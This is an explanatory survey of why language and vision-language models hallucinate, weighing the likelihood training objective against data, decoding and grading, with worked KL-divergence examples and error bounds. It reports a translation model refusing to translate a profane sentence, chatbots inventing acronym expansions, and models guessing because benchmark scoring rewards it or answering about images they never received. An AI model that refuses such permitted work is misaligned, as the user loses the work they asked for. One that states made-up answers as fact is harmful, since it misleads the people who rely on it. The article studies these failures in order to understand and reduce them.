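# Overgeneration in language and vision-language models: whether likelihood training explains hallucination and the reluctance to refuse

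## What overgeneration is and how it is measured

A language model continues text, and a vision-language model does the same with an image as part of its input. Both sometimes write things that neither the facts nor the input supports. Neural Baby Talk, a captioning system from 2018, described a photograph with no bench in it as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018, *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*). In a text-only test in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match. All three were wrong, and none replied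 that it did not know.

One explanation for both failures is that developers train these models to give the highest possible probability to real examples. That objective penalizes a model heavily for missing something real, but only lightly for leaving probability on things that never occur. On this account, the model produces nonexistent benches and acronyms because it has left some probability on them. This explanation is hard to test because the training data, the procedure that picks the words, and the way developers grade answers could each produce the same mistakes.

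### A word with several uses

Linguists applied the word "overgeneration" to grammars. A grammar that a computer can run should produce all and only the sentences of a language. According to Gardent and Kow, in *Spotting Overgeneration Suspects*, most grammars both undergenerate, leaving out real sentences, and overgenerate, licensing strings that are not sentences. The French grammar they debugged turned 140 test meanings into 28,167 strings, some of which put the adjective before the article, as in *riche l'homme part* ("rich the man leaves"). Thirteen corrections removed 70% of the output. Gardent and Kow also counted a string as overgeneration if it did not fit the input meaning, even if it was good French. This part of their definition is close to the modern complaint about language models.

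With a probabilistic model, a low probability can be read as a sign that a string is junk, as Osborne (2008) pointed out in *a problem about overgeneration*, a message to a mailing list. A neural language model gives every possible string some probability, so by the old all-or-nothing test every such model overgenerates. The useful measures are how much probability the model gives to bad strings and how often it produces them.

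"Overgeneration" has no settled meaning in machine learning. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024), a contest in detecting hallucinations, counted a fluent output as overgeneration if it contained something that does not follow from a reference text. Vasileva and Sim, who work for a translation company, use the word in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) for anything a model adds to a translation. This includes harmless prefixes such as "Translation into Italian:", but also a Dutch sentence about a missile programme in which the model named North Korea although the English original named no country. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses the word for a response of more than 20,000 tokens, whether true or false. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) use another term for the idea in *MixCE*, where they write that likelihood-trained models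 may "over-generalize".

In the sense relevant to the training objective, a model overgenerates when it gives probability to, and produces, content that the facts or the input do not support. A hallucination is a particular case of this, a plausible statement in the output that is false or unsupported by the input.

Whether an output counts as supported depends on the reference it is checked against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who works on general questions would call it correct. Even with an agreed reference, people disagree. Mickus and colleagues had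 five annotators judge each of 4,000 outputs, and the annotators split on roughly 30% of the items, in one case over whether a "cigarette" has to contain tobacco. This disagreement alone is reason to treat small differences between published hallucination rates with some suspicion.

### From probabilities to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

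p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

To see how this can go wrong, suppose a model asked what PGGB stands for gives a probability of 0.04 to "I" as its first token, the start of "I don't know", and 0.60 to "PGGB", the start of "PGGB stands for". After "PGGB stands for", nearly all the fluent continuations are names, so the model is committed to answering several tokens before it produces the answer. No single name has to be likely. "Polynomial" may be the top candidate with a probability of only 0.03, because hundreds of other candidates share the rest.

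A vision-language model adds an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into a list of vectors. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, in which a projection module links the encoder to an ordinary language model. Each factor in the product then depends on the image as well as on the earlier words. The model's language prior, which is what it predicts from text alone before using the image or other evidence, still influences the output. Rohrbach and colleagues give the example of a caption that begins "A plate of food with broccoli and a". The captioning system wrote "fork" next, the word their text-only model ranked first, ahead of "spoon" and "bowl". Their image-only model found a bowl, broccoli, carrots and a dining table.

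*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant. They first fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses, then use reinforcement learning to push it towards responses that score well under a second model trained on people's preferences. A vision-language model usually starts from a pretrained language model, so it already has a language prior before it is trained on any images.

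Decoding is the procedure that uses a trained model's probabilities to choose a text. It can take the most probable token each time, draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, or extend several partial texts in parallel and return the best one (beam search). It continues until it picks the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the text, or reaches a length limit.

### Three different failures

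A false statement of fact, such as a wrong birthday, contradicts the facts about the world, while a mention of an absent object, such as the bench, contradicts the image, even if the image supports everything else in the caption. The remaining failure is answering when the model should have abstained, meaning declined to answer with a response such as "I don't know" or "the image does not show this".

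These overlap. The PGGB replies were false, and the model should have abstained instead of giving them. But a model can also answer correctly when it should have abstained. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) studies models that receive a question about, say, a chest X-ray together with a black rectangle or somebody else's scan, and answer as though they had the right image. The answers to many such questions can be guessed from the wording, so a model can be right without any evidence, and counting wrong answers will miss these cases. Following earlier work, Ahmed and colleagues call such an answer a mirage and distinguish it from invented detail in a valid image. The opposite mistake, declining a question that the model could have answered correctly, is false abstention.

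Refusing a harmful request is a different matter. There the model may have all the knowledge it needs and declines because of what the request contains. Vasileva and Sim came across a translation model that apologised and would not translate a sentence with profanity in it. It lacked no evidence. (They filed the apology under overgeneration, since none of it was in the source.)

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* also distinguishes "confabulations", which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed, from errors that are the same each time, such as when a model repeats a common misconception. A remedy for one kind of error may not fix the other.

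### Counting the errors

Rohrbach and colleagues' measure, CHAIR, checks the objects that a caption mentions against a list of what is in the picture. The per-object score is the number of absent objects mentioned divided by all objects mentioned, and the per-sentence score is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. The bench caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, so its per-object score is 1/3. Another system's caption for the same photograph, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", scored 0/2. Together, the two captions have a per-object score of 1/5 and a per-sentence score of 1/2. CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object and does not penalize omissions.

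The per-mention and per-caption rates can differ widely. Neural Baby Talk got 5.4% of its object mentions wrong, and 7.4% of its captions contained at least one wrong object. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied open model, Alvi and colleagues report 15.3% of mentions and 53% of captions. The setups differ, so the two models can be compared only roughly, but LLaVA's descriptions run to more than one paragraph, and a model that mentions more objects has more chances to get one wrong. Researchers disagree about how much length distorts these scores.

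POPE, introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), tests a model with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of checking which objects it mentions on its own. Each image gets six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). If a model says yes to all three present objects and to one absent one, its accuracy is 5/6. Its precision, the share of its yeses that are right, is 3/4, and its recall, the share of present objects that it confirms, is 3/3. It says yes to 4 of the 6 questions, where 3 would be correct. A model that always says no never affirms an absent object, but its recall is zero. The absent objects can be chosen at random, because they are common, or because they often appear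 alongside objects in the image. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) describes this last, adversarial set as the hardest because it targets reliance on language priors.

The usual test for facts is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" is slightly broader than "I don't know". *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) explains that the category covers any response that neither fully gives the answer nor contradicts it, so vague responses can also count.

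*Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) reports results for two models. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and left 52 unattempted, while the older o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong and left 1 unattempted. Across all questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 46% of its attempted questions correctly (22 of 48), compared with 24% for o4-mini (24 of 99).

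The newer model appears to know more. Kalai and colleagues ran a similar pair of models twice, once with the questions alone and once with an added instruction to make a best guess because only fully correct answers earn credit. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
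| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20% |

When both models guess, their results are nearly the same. Almost all of GPT-5-mini's lower error rate came from declining to answer, and it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When instructed to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, which added about 6 points of correct answers and 56 points of wrong ones. Knowing when to decline is a useful skill, but it is separate from knowing the answers. A low error rate therefore means little without the number of questions attempted, since a model that answered one question correctly and skipped the other 4,325 would have no errors.

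### Four candidate causes

Huang and colleagues sort the causes of hallucination into data, training and inference. It helps to split training into what the loss rewards and how developers grade the answers, which gives four possible causes.

The evidence that the likelihood objective causes overgeneration would be strong if changing only the loss, with the same data, model and decoding, reduced unsupported content without reducing valid content. If valid content also fell, the new loss may only have made the model produce less.

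Training data can contain falsehoods, mention a fact once or never, and show some objects together most of the time, such as plates with forks. It can also lack any example of a question paired with the wrong image. Keeping the loss fixed and changing the examples tests whether the data is responsible. However, the effects of the data and the objective are hard to separate. Ahmed and colleagues attribute mirages to the standard loss, but in their ablations the effective part of the remedy is a set of added examples with blank and wrong images, on which the model learns to decline through the same kind of loss.

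Decoding causes an error when the model ranks a true continuation first but the decoding procedure selects a false one. Comparing outputs from the same weights under several decoding procedures would reveal such errors. If the model still makes an error when it always takes the most probable token, random sampling cannot be the cause.

Grading can also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that most popular benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. A model that gets some credit for abstaining should therefore turn errors into abstentions without learning any new facts. The table above gives related evidence, since one sentence about scoring changed GPT-5-mini's behaviour on most of the questions. This shows that a model responds to scoring rules in its prompt, but not that accuracy leaderboards taught models to guess. Captioning had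 a similar incentive years earlier. CIDEr, a standard score for captions, gave the bench caption 0.87 and the correct one 0.54, although another score, METEOR, ranked the correct one higher.

All four can act at once, and the captioning experiments of Rohrbach and colleagues show them interacting. When developers trained a system called TopDown to maximise CIDEr directly, instead of using the usual likelihood loss, the share of its captions with an absent object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. This changed the training objective, but the new objective was also the grading scheme. Decoding interacted with both. Beam search with five candidates gave fewer absent objects than smaller beams for systems trained on likelihood, but more for Att2In, which was also trained on CIDEr. Absent objects appeared in 12.2% of Att2In's captions with five candidates, against 10.8% when the search kept only one.

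## What maximum likelihood rewards and what it leaves unpunished

The loss that TopDown's developers replaced with CIDEr is the one nearly every language model starts from. Write p(x) for the share of the training data made up of the text x, and q(x) for the probability that the model gives to x. Maximum likelihood training looks for the q under which the training texts are most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product of their probabilities into a sum, so this is the same as making the average of −ln q(x) over the data as small as possible. That average is the cross-entropy:

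cross-entropy = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

Part of it depends on the data alone. Even a perfect model, with q = p, has a cross-entropy of −Σ p(x) ln p(x), which is the entropy of the data. Subtracting this fixed amount leaves

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) + Σ p(x) ln p(x) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The right-hand side is the forward KL divergence from data to model, KL(p‖q), which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Training cannot change the entropy of the data, so every reduction in cross-entropy is an equal reduction in forward KL. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, extends the derivation to single tokens. Since q(x) is a product of next-token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum with one term for each token in the training data. Fitting whole texts is therefore the same task as fitting every next-token prediction, with common contexts counting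 for more.

The reverse KL divergence swaps the two distributions: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)]. It averages over the model's outputs, while the forward version averages over the data.

### The price of missing and the price of leaking

The forward KL weights each term by p(x). If a text makes up a tenth of the data and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, its term is 0.1 × ln(100,000), or about 1.15, and this grows without limit as q(x) approaches zero. A text that never occurs has p(x) = 0, so it adds nothing, however much probability the model gives it.

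There is still an indirect cost, because probabilities sum to 1 and whatever sits on nonexistent texts is missing from the real ones. Suppose a model gets the proportions among real texts exactly right but leaks a share e of its probability onto errors. Every real text then has q(x) = (1 − e) p(x), and

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [1 / (1 − e)] = −ln(1 − e)

If a model puts 5% of its probability on texts with p(x) = 0 and spreads the rest in proportion to p, the forward KL is about 0.05 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). If it puts half its probability on such texts, the forward KL is 0.69 nats. The forward KL becomes infinite only when the model gives zero probability to a real text. The reverse KL is infinite for any leak onto texts with p(x) = 0, but only 0.69 nats for a model that drops half of the real texts, measured by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion.

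*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes an image model that outputs white noise 99% of the time and samples from an excellent model the other 1%. Its log-likelihood is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, below the excellent model's. Even on 32×32 colour images, the log-likelihoods of competing models can differ by thousands of nats, so the penalty for outputting mostly noise would be barely noticeable.

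The mixture doesn't describe a chatbot well. Theis and colleagues also show that once part of a real image is given, nearly all the weight shifts to the good component, because noise almost never produces pixels like those in a real image. A prompt in ordinary English would have the same effect. For question answering, the leakage that matters is therefore the probability the model assigns to bad continuations given the prompt.

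*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same asymmetry by rewriting next-token training as a form of reinforcement learning. In this version, the correct token earns a reward of 1/q and every other token earns zero, so wrong tokens lose probability only because the total has to stay at 1. Each update still lowers a wrong token's score in proportion to its current probability, so a wrong token at 20% falls quickly and one at 0.001% barely moves.

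### Two bad models

In a small example, there are four possible outputs, the last two of which are errors, and the data contain a few errors. Model A spreads its probability evenly over all four outputs, while model B puts nearly all of its probability on one valid output.

| | Valid 1 | Valid 2 | Error 1 | Error 2 | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
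| Model A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.27 | 50% |
| Model B | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 | 2% |

For A, the forward KL is 0.98 × ln(0.49/0.25) + 0.02 × ln(0.01/0.25) = 0.659 − 0.064 = 0.595. B gives the errors the same probabilities as the data does, so their terms are zero and its forward KL is 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.97) + 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.01) = −0.335 + 1.907 = 1.572. The only term that adds to B's penalty is the 1.907 from the valid output that B almost never produces.

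So maximum likelihood selects A, half of whose output is wrong, and the reverse KL selects B. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is 0.48 for both. The two models are equally bad by that symmetric measure, so the choice between them depends only on the direction of the KL divergence.

A does better here only because it is compared with B. A model with probabilities (0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10) has a forward KL of 0.15, which is lower than both, and a model that matches the data distribution exactly has a forward KL of 0.

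### Why a perfect fit would not leak

The main objection to blaming the loss is that a model that exactly matches error-free data produces no errors, and the forward and reverse KL are then both zero. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, was an early advocate of the view that likelihood training leads models to "overgeneralise", but he notes that minimising either divergence recovers the true distribution, given a flexible enough model and enough data. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, add that when a model is already close to its target, minimising either divergence moves its parameters in the same direction to a first approximation. The difference between the divergences can matter only when something prevents the model from fitting perfectly.

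Limited model capacity can cause overgeneration. Theis and colleagues fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to data that form several clusters. The maximum likelihood fit stretched over all the clusters and put a lot of probability on the empty space between them. With two other objectives, the distribution fitted one cluster and left out the rest. Aboulalaâ treats this kind of mismatch between model and data as normal for language models, since no network of fixed size can represent the true distribution of text exactly. Imperfect optimisation may also be a cause, as developers usually stop training before the loss has settled.

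Finite data raise a different problem. A model that matched its training sample exactly could only repeat it, so a useful model has to give probability to texts it has never seen. The training loss doesn't distinguish true unseen texts from false ones, because both have a frequency of zero in the sample. How the model divides probability among them depends on how it generalises from similar contexts. OpenAI's paper builds on this problem to derive a lower bound on errors about rare facts.

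Finite data also explain why developers do not switch to the reverse KL. Computing it requires p(x) for whatever the model writes, and developers have only a sample. Any new sentence has a frequency of zero in that sample, so if they used sample frequencies for p(x), the reverse KL would be infinite for every model that wrote anything new. Huszár recommends the reverse KL as an ideal, arguing that a person judging samples one at a time notices implausible ones, but he concedes that it is not a practical training objective.

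Do real language models sit far enough from a perfect fit for any of this to matter? Zucchet and Linderman have the most direct evidence. They consider what happens to the loss if all the scores in a model's final layer are multiplied by the same number. At the end of successful training, a small change of this kind should neither raise nor lower the loss, and from that condition they derive

entropy of the model = entropy of the data + KL(p‖q)

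where each quantity is an average over next-token predictions on the training data. A model that cannot match its data is therefore more spread out than the data, by exactly the remaining forward KL. (Model A obeys the rule: 0.79 + 0.60 = 1.39, the entropy of an even choice among four outputs.) The entropy of the data is unknown, but the right-hand side equals the cross-entropy loss, which anyone with the training data can measure. They compared entropy with loss in the OLMo 2 models, whose developers published the data along with the weights, and the two agreed closely at every size. The Pythia models gave the same result.

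From this they conclude that pretrained models tend to assign some probability to text outside the range of the data and do not tend to be overconfident. The measurement supports the second claim better than the first, because entropy also rises when a model flattens the odds among valid tokens. For example, a model might give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two good synonyms that appear in the data in proportions of 0.9 and 0.1, which nobody would call an error. The result establishes that the fit is imperfect in the direction the theory predicts, but how much of the excess falls on false content remains open.

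### From a small leak to a wrong text

A language model cannot reduce its leakage to exactly zero. The network computes a score z for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

q(token v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u)

The softmax gives every token some probability, because the exponential of any finite score is positive. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) points out that in real language, grammar and meaning rule out most of the vocabulary at most positions. Suppose one token is right and the other 50,000 are wrong and have equal scores. To hold the wrong tokens to a combined probability of 1%, the right token has to score 15.4 higher than each of them, and to hold them to 0.1%, it has to score 17.7 higher. Training can keep widening the gap, but each step gains less.

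A small chance of error at each token becomes a large one over a whole text. If 1% of the probability at each token goes to errors, and errors at different tokens are independent, a text of 100 tokens has about a 63% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Yet these errors add only about 0.01 nats per token to the loss, or 1 nat for the whole text. A model whose average uncertainty equals an even choice among ten tokens has a loss of 2.3 nats per token, so eliminating the errors would improve its loss by less than half a percent. Aboulalaâ considers a more severe case, with 3% of the probability on implausible tokens and a text of 500 tokens, where an error is practically certain.

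The assumption of independence is doubtful. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that reliability over long outputs depends on a few decision points and that most tokens carry little risk. If only five of the 100 tokens could go wrong, each with a probability of 1%, about 5% of texts would contain an error. But on repetitive tasks with one correct output, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy was nearly perfect for short sequences and then collapsed around a certain length. The collapse was steeper than independent errors would produce because earlier steps were making later ones worse. The 63% figure shows how quickly a small error rate can grow, but the true rate for a given task could be much higher or lower.

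Errors might compound because the model sees only prefixes written by people during training, but continues its own text in use. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the guarantee for log-loss training does not get worse as texts get longer if the set of models that training can choose from includes the true distribution. Otherwise, next-token training can return a model whose error grows in proportion to text length, even when the set contains a good model.

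This supports the claim that limited capacity makes the loss harmful. It also weakens the case against likelihood in particular, because Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every objective that sums per-token losses faces the same barrier. Methods that avoid it exist in theory but require too much computation to run.

The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so leakage is never zero. That doesn't explain why so much of it falls on plausible names, which are the kind of error people complain about. A very unlikely token picked at random produces gibberish, but "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" is fluent, and its tokens were probably among the model's most likely candidates.

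### Precision and coverage

Models A and B fail in opposite ways, so describing their failures takes two numbers. Precision is the share of a model's output that is valid, and coverage is the share of valid content that the model can or does produce. Verine and colleagues follow earlier work on image generators and define both relative to the data. In the simplest version, precision is the probability that the model q gives to outputs that occur under the data distribution p, and coverage, which they call recall, is the probability that p gives to outputs that can occur under q.

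For a softmax model the simple version of coverage is always 1, since such a model can produce anything. The refined version compares the amounts, using a tolerance λ:

precision = Σ min(λ p(x), q(x))

coverage = Σ min(p(x), q(x) / λ)

With λ = 10, precision stops counting a model's output once it exceeds ten times the share in the data. With λ = 0.1, coverage counts a real output in full as long as the model gives it at least a tenth of its true share. On these settings model A has a precision of 0.70 and a coverage of 1.00, and model B has 1.00 and 0.61. (A's precision is above 0.50 because the data contain a few of the same errors.)

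Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a related quantity that counts failures, so lower is better:

Cov_N = the probability, for an output x drawn from the data, that p(x) / q(x) ≥ N

Cov₁₀ is therefore the share of real content to which the model gives a tenth or less of its true probability. It is 0 for model A, whose largest ratio is 1.96, and 0.49 for model B, because the neglected output has a ratio of 49.

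Their main theorem is that maximum likelihood training keeps this number small. With n training examples drawn from p, and for any N of at least 8, the trained model satisfies with high probability, up to constant factors,

Cov_N ≤ (fine term) / ln N + (coarse term)

Both terms measure how many different models training could have chosen from, relative to n. The fine term counts models as different when their probabilities differ slightly, while the coarse term counts them as different only when their probabilities differ by a factor that grows with N. Neither term explicitly contains the length of the text.

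The proof uses the same unbounded penalty as before. Suppose a model gives a sizeable share of real content less than 1/N of its true probability. Some of that content will appear in the training set, and each such example lowers the model's log-likelihood by at least ln N relative to the true distribution. The other examples cannot make up for this loss, because no model scores much higher than the true distribution on data drawn from it. The model's likelihood is therefore lower than that of the true distribution, so maximum likelihood cannot select it.

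Coverage can be good even when the forward KL is very high. If an answer is correct once in 1,000 cases and the training set has 500 examples, there is a 61% chance that the answer never appears. The best fit to the sample then gives it zero probability, which makes the forward KL to the true distribution infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1% of the real content. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the forward KL grew in proportion to sequence length while Cov_N stayed level. In some training runs, they also found that coverage got worse late in training while the KL kept improving, so a falling loss does not guarantee better coverage at every step.

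Coverage is useful because later training can build on it. One simple procedure, best-of-N, draws N answers and keeps the one that scores highest on some test. If a model gives correct answers a probability of 5%, a batch of 64 has a 96% chance of containing at least one. If the probability is 0.01%, that chance is 0.6%. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. They rely on other studies for evidence that reinforcement learning fails without coverage, and the minimum coverage it needs is unknown.

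This is a defence of the likelihood loss, in which pretraining keeps many possible answers and later stages remove the bad ones. It depends on being able to recognise a bad answer. A proof or a program can be checked, but checking an obscure person's birthday requires already having the correct date. Someone who takes the first reply from the model that puts 5% of its probability on correct answers gets a wrong reply 95% of the time.

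The theorem also doesn't guarantee precision. The 99% noise mixture gives every real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model gives it, so if the excellent model were exact, the mixture would have perfect coverage for any N above 100. The proof also assumes that the set of available models includes the true distribution, and under that condition the asymmetry between missing and leaking should fade anyway. Chen and colleagues have some results without that assumption, but they are weaker in general.

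Wu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that spreading probability more widely always helps later training. They pretrained models of up to 20 billion parameters with variants of cross-entropy. The variants that concentrated probability on the correct token gave a better start for reinforcement learning on mathematics than those that kept the distribution flat. All the models reached similarly low perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, so the concentrated models may have lost little coverage.

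### What the argument predicts

If the asymmetry causes overgeneration, leakage should shrink as models fit their data better. The OLMo 2 results are consistent with this, since the larger models had lower loss and lower entropy. A loss that penalizes leakage more heavily should also raise precision, but reduce coverage somewhat wherever the model cannot fit the data.

The argument predicts scattered errors. A model that cannot match its data under forward KL becomes too uncertain and puts a little probability on many wrong answers, so repeated sampling should produce different ones. An error that a model repeats with confidence does not fit this pattern. Common misconceptions are the clearest case. They are in the training data, so a perfect fit would reproduce them, just as an exact copy of the data in the four-output example would be wrong 2% of the time. Aboulalaâ observes that the training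 objective does not refer to the world. A model can be perfectly calibrated about the next token and still give high probability to a false statement that people often write.

The argument explains least about inputs that training never included. The loss is an average over contexts in the training data, so a context that never occurs there has zero weight. If no training example resembles a question about a chest X-ray paired with a black rectangle, the loss is the same whether the model responds to that input by describing a fracture or by saying that it cannot see an X-ray. Replacing the forward KL with the reverse KL on the same training contexts would not change this, because the missing context has zero weight in both averages.

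The model's response to such an input depends on how it generalises from the inputs it was trained on. Zucchet and Linderman's results include a mild example of how little the loss controls outside its own data. After instruction fine-tuning, the entropy rule still held for the OLMo 2 models on the fine-tuning data, but no longer on the pretraining data they had once fitted. Answers about missing images must therefore have another explanation, such as the image-text pairs used in training or the model's language prior.

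## Why rare facts produce errors even when the training data are correct

Questions about missing images are unusual, but questions about facts that the training text never mentions are common, and the loss barely constrains the answers to either. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, imagine a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But a program that generates whole posts from the same probabilities will nearly always write false ones, because hardly any of the possible combinations of person, food, place and day ever happened.

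Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, meaning that no rule can derive them from other text. By contrast, an inequality such as 572 < 120523 is systematic, so a model can get it right without having seen it. Kalai and Vempala proved that, for arbitrary facts, a model whose probabilities match the data must produce false statements even if the training data contain no errors. A simple count over the training data gives the approximate rate of these false statements.

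### Counting the missing facts

The missing mass is the probability that the next fact from a source is absent from the training sample. The standard estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, is the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found only once in the sample. If one example is removed, the rest lack its fact only if that fact was a singleton. The singleton rate is therefore the share of examples that would have been new to someone who had read all the others. If half of 10,000 posts about lunches report something that no other post reports, the next post has about a 50% chance of reporting something new.

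A model is calibrated if its probabilities agree with the frequencies of things. In Kalai and Vempala's version, the statements to which the model gives a probability of z must have an average frequency of z in the source. Such a model gives unseen statements roughly the same total probability as the source does, which is the missing mass. It cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. With a probability of at least 99%,

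hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / false alternatives) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents and miscalibration runs from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that each document states at most one fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

The lower bound on a calibrated model's hallucination rate cannot be much higher than the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that memorises the training facts. It outputs a random unseen statement with probability equal to the singleton rate, and a memorised fact the rest of the time. This algorithm is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton rate.

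The third term of the bound is negligible for lunches because they have an enormous number of false alternatives. Each birthday has only 364 wrong dates, which makes the term 300/364, or 0.82, so the bound is uninformative about birthdays unless more than 82% of them are singletons.

### Writing is at least as hard as judging

In their *Nature* article of April 2026, Kalai and colleagues derived a more general result that avoids this problem and also covers prompts and abstentions. They begin with the task of deciding whether a given text is valid. Any language model can do this without further training by accepting every text whose probability is above some cut-off. They show that a calibrated model that does badly at this task must also generate errors.

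The test for the task draws half its items from the training distribution, which contains only valid texts, and half uniformly from the possible errors. Let |V| be the number of valid texts and |E| the number of errors, and set the cut-off at 1/|E|. As before, p is the distribution of the data and q is the model. Theorem 1 of the article is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − d

The error rate is the probability that the model writes an error. The last term, d, is a calibration gap. If T is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the cut-off, then d = |q(T) − p(T)|, the absolute difference between how often the model writes such texts and how often they occur in the data.

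For example, suppose that a source mentions the birthdays of ten people equally often. There are 10 true statements and 3,640 false ones. A training sample covers eight of the people. The model gives each of those eight birthdays its correct probability of 0.1 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the 730 possible statements about the other two people, so each gets 1/3,650, just under the cut-off of 1/3,640. Used as a classifier, the model accepts the eight birthdays and rejects everything else, including the true birthdays of the other two people. Those two statements are a fifth of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%. The gap d is zero, since the model and the data both give the eight birthdays a total probability of 0.8. By the theorem, the error rate is at least 2 × 10% − 10/3,640 = 19.7%. The actual rate is 0.2 × 728/730, or 19.9%.

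The proof treats texts above and below the cut-off separately.

Above the threshold of 1/|E|, the classifier's only mistakes are the errors it accepts. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model gives each accepted error a probability of more than 1/|E|. The model therefore generates these errors at more than twice the rate they contribute to the classifier's misclassification rate.

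Below the cut-off, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Valid texts make up half of the test, so twice this part of the misclassification rate is p(B), the share of the data below the cut-off. The share of the model's output below the cut-off, q(B), differs from p(B) by exactly d. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of q(B), because there are only |V| of them, each with a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest of q(B) is error and is at least p(B) − d − |V|/|E|. Adding the parts above and below the cut-off gives the theorem.

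Theorem 2 extends this to prompts. The ratio |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses for any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses for any prompt.

### Where the likelihood loss comes in

The proof does not depend on the training method and would hold even for a program written by hand. Likelihood training matters because it makes d small.

Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, work through the derivation. Multiply the model's probability for every text in T by 1 + a, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1 again. The cross-entropy becomes

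loss(a) = loss(0) + ln(1 + a q(T)) − p(T) ln(1 + a)

and its slope at a = 0 is q(T) − p(T). The size of that slope is d. If d is not zero, a small change in one direction or the other lowers the loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss has d = 0, provided that it is flexible enough to make the change.

In the birthday example, we can keep the model's knowledge fixed and vary only how much probability it gives to the eight birthdays in its training data.

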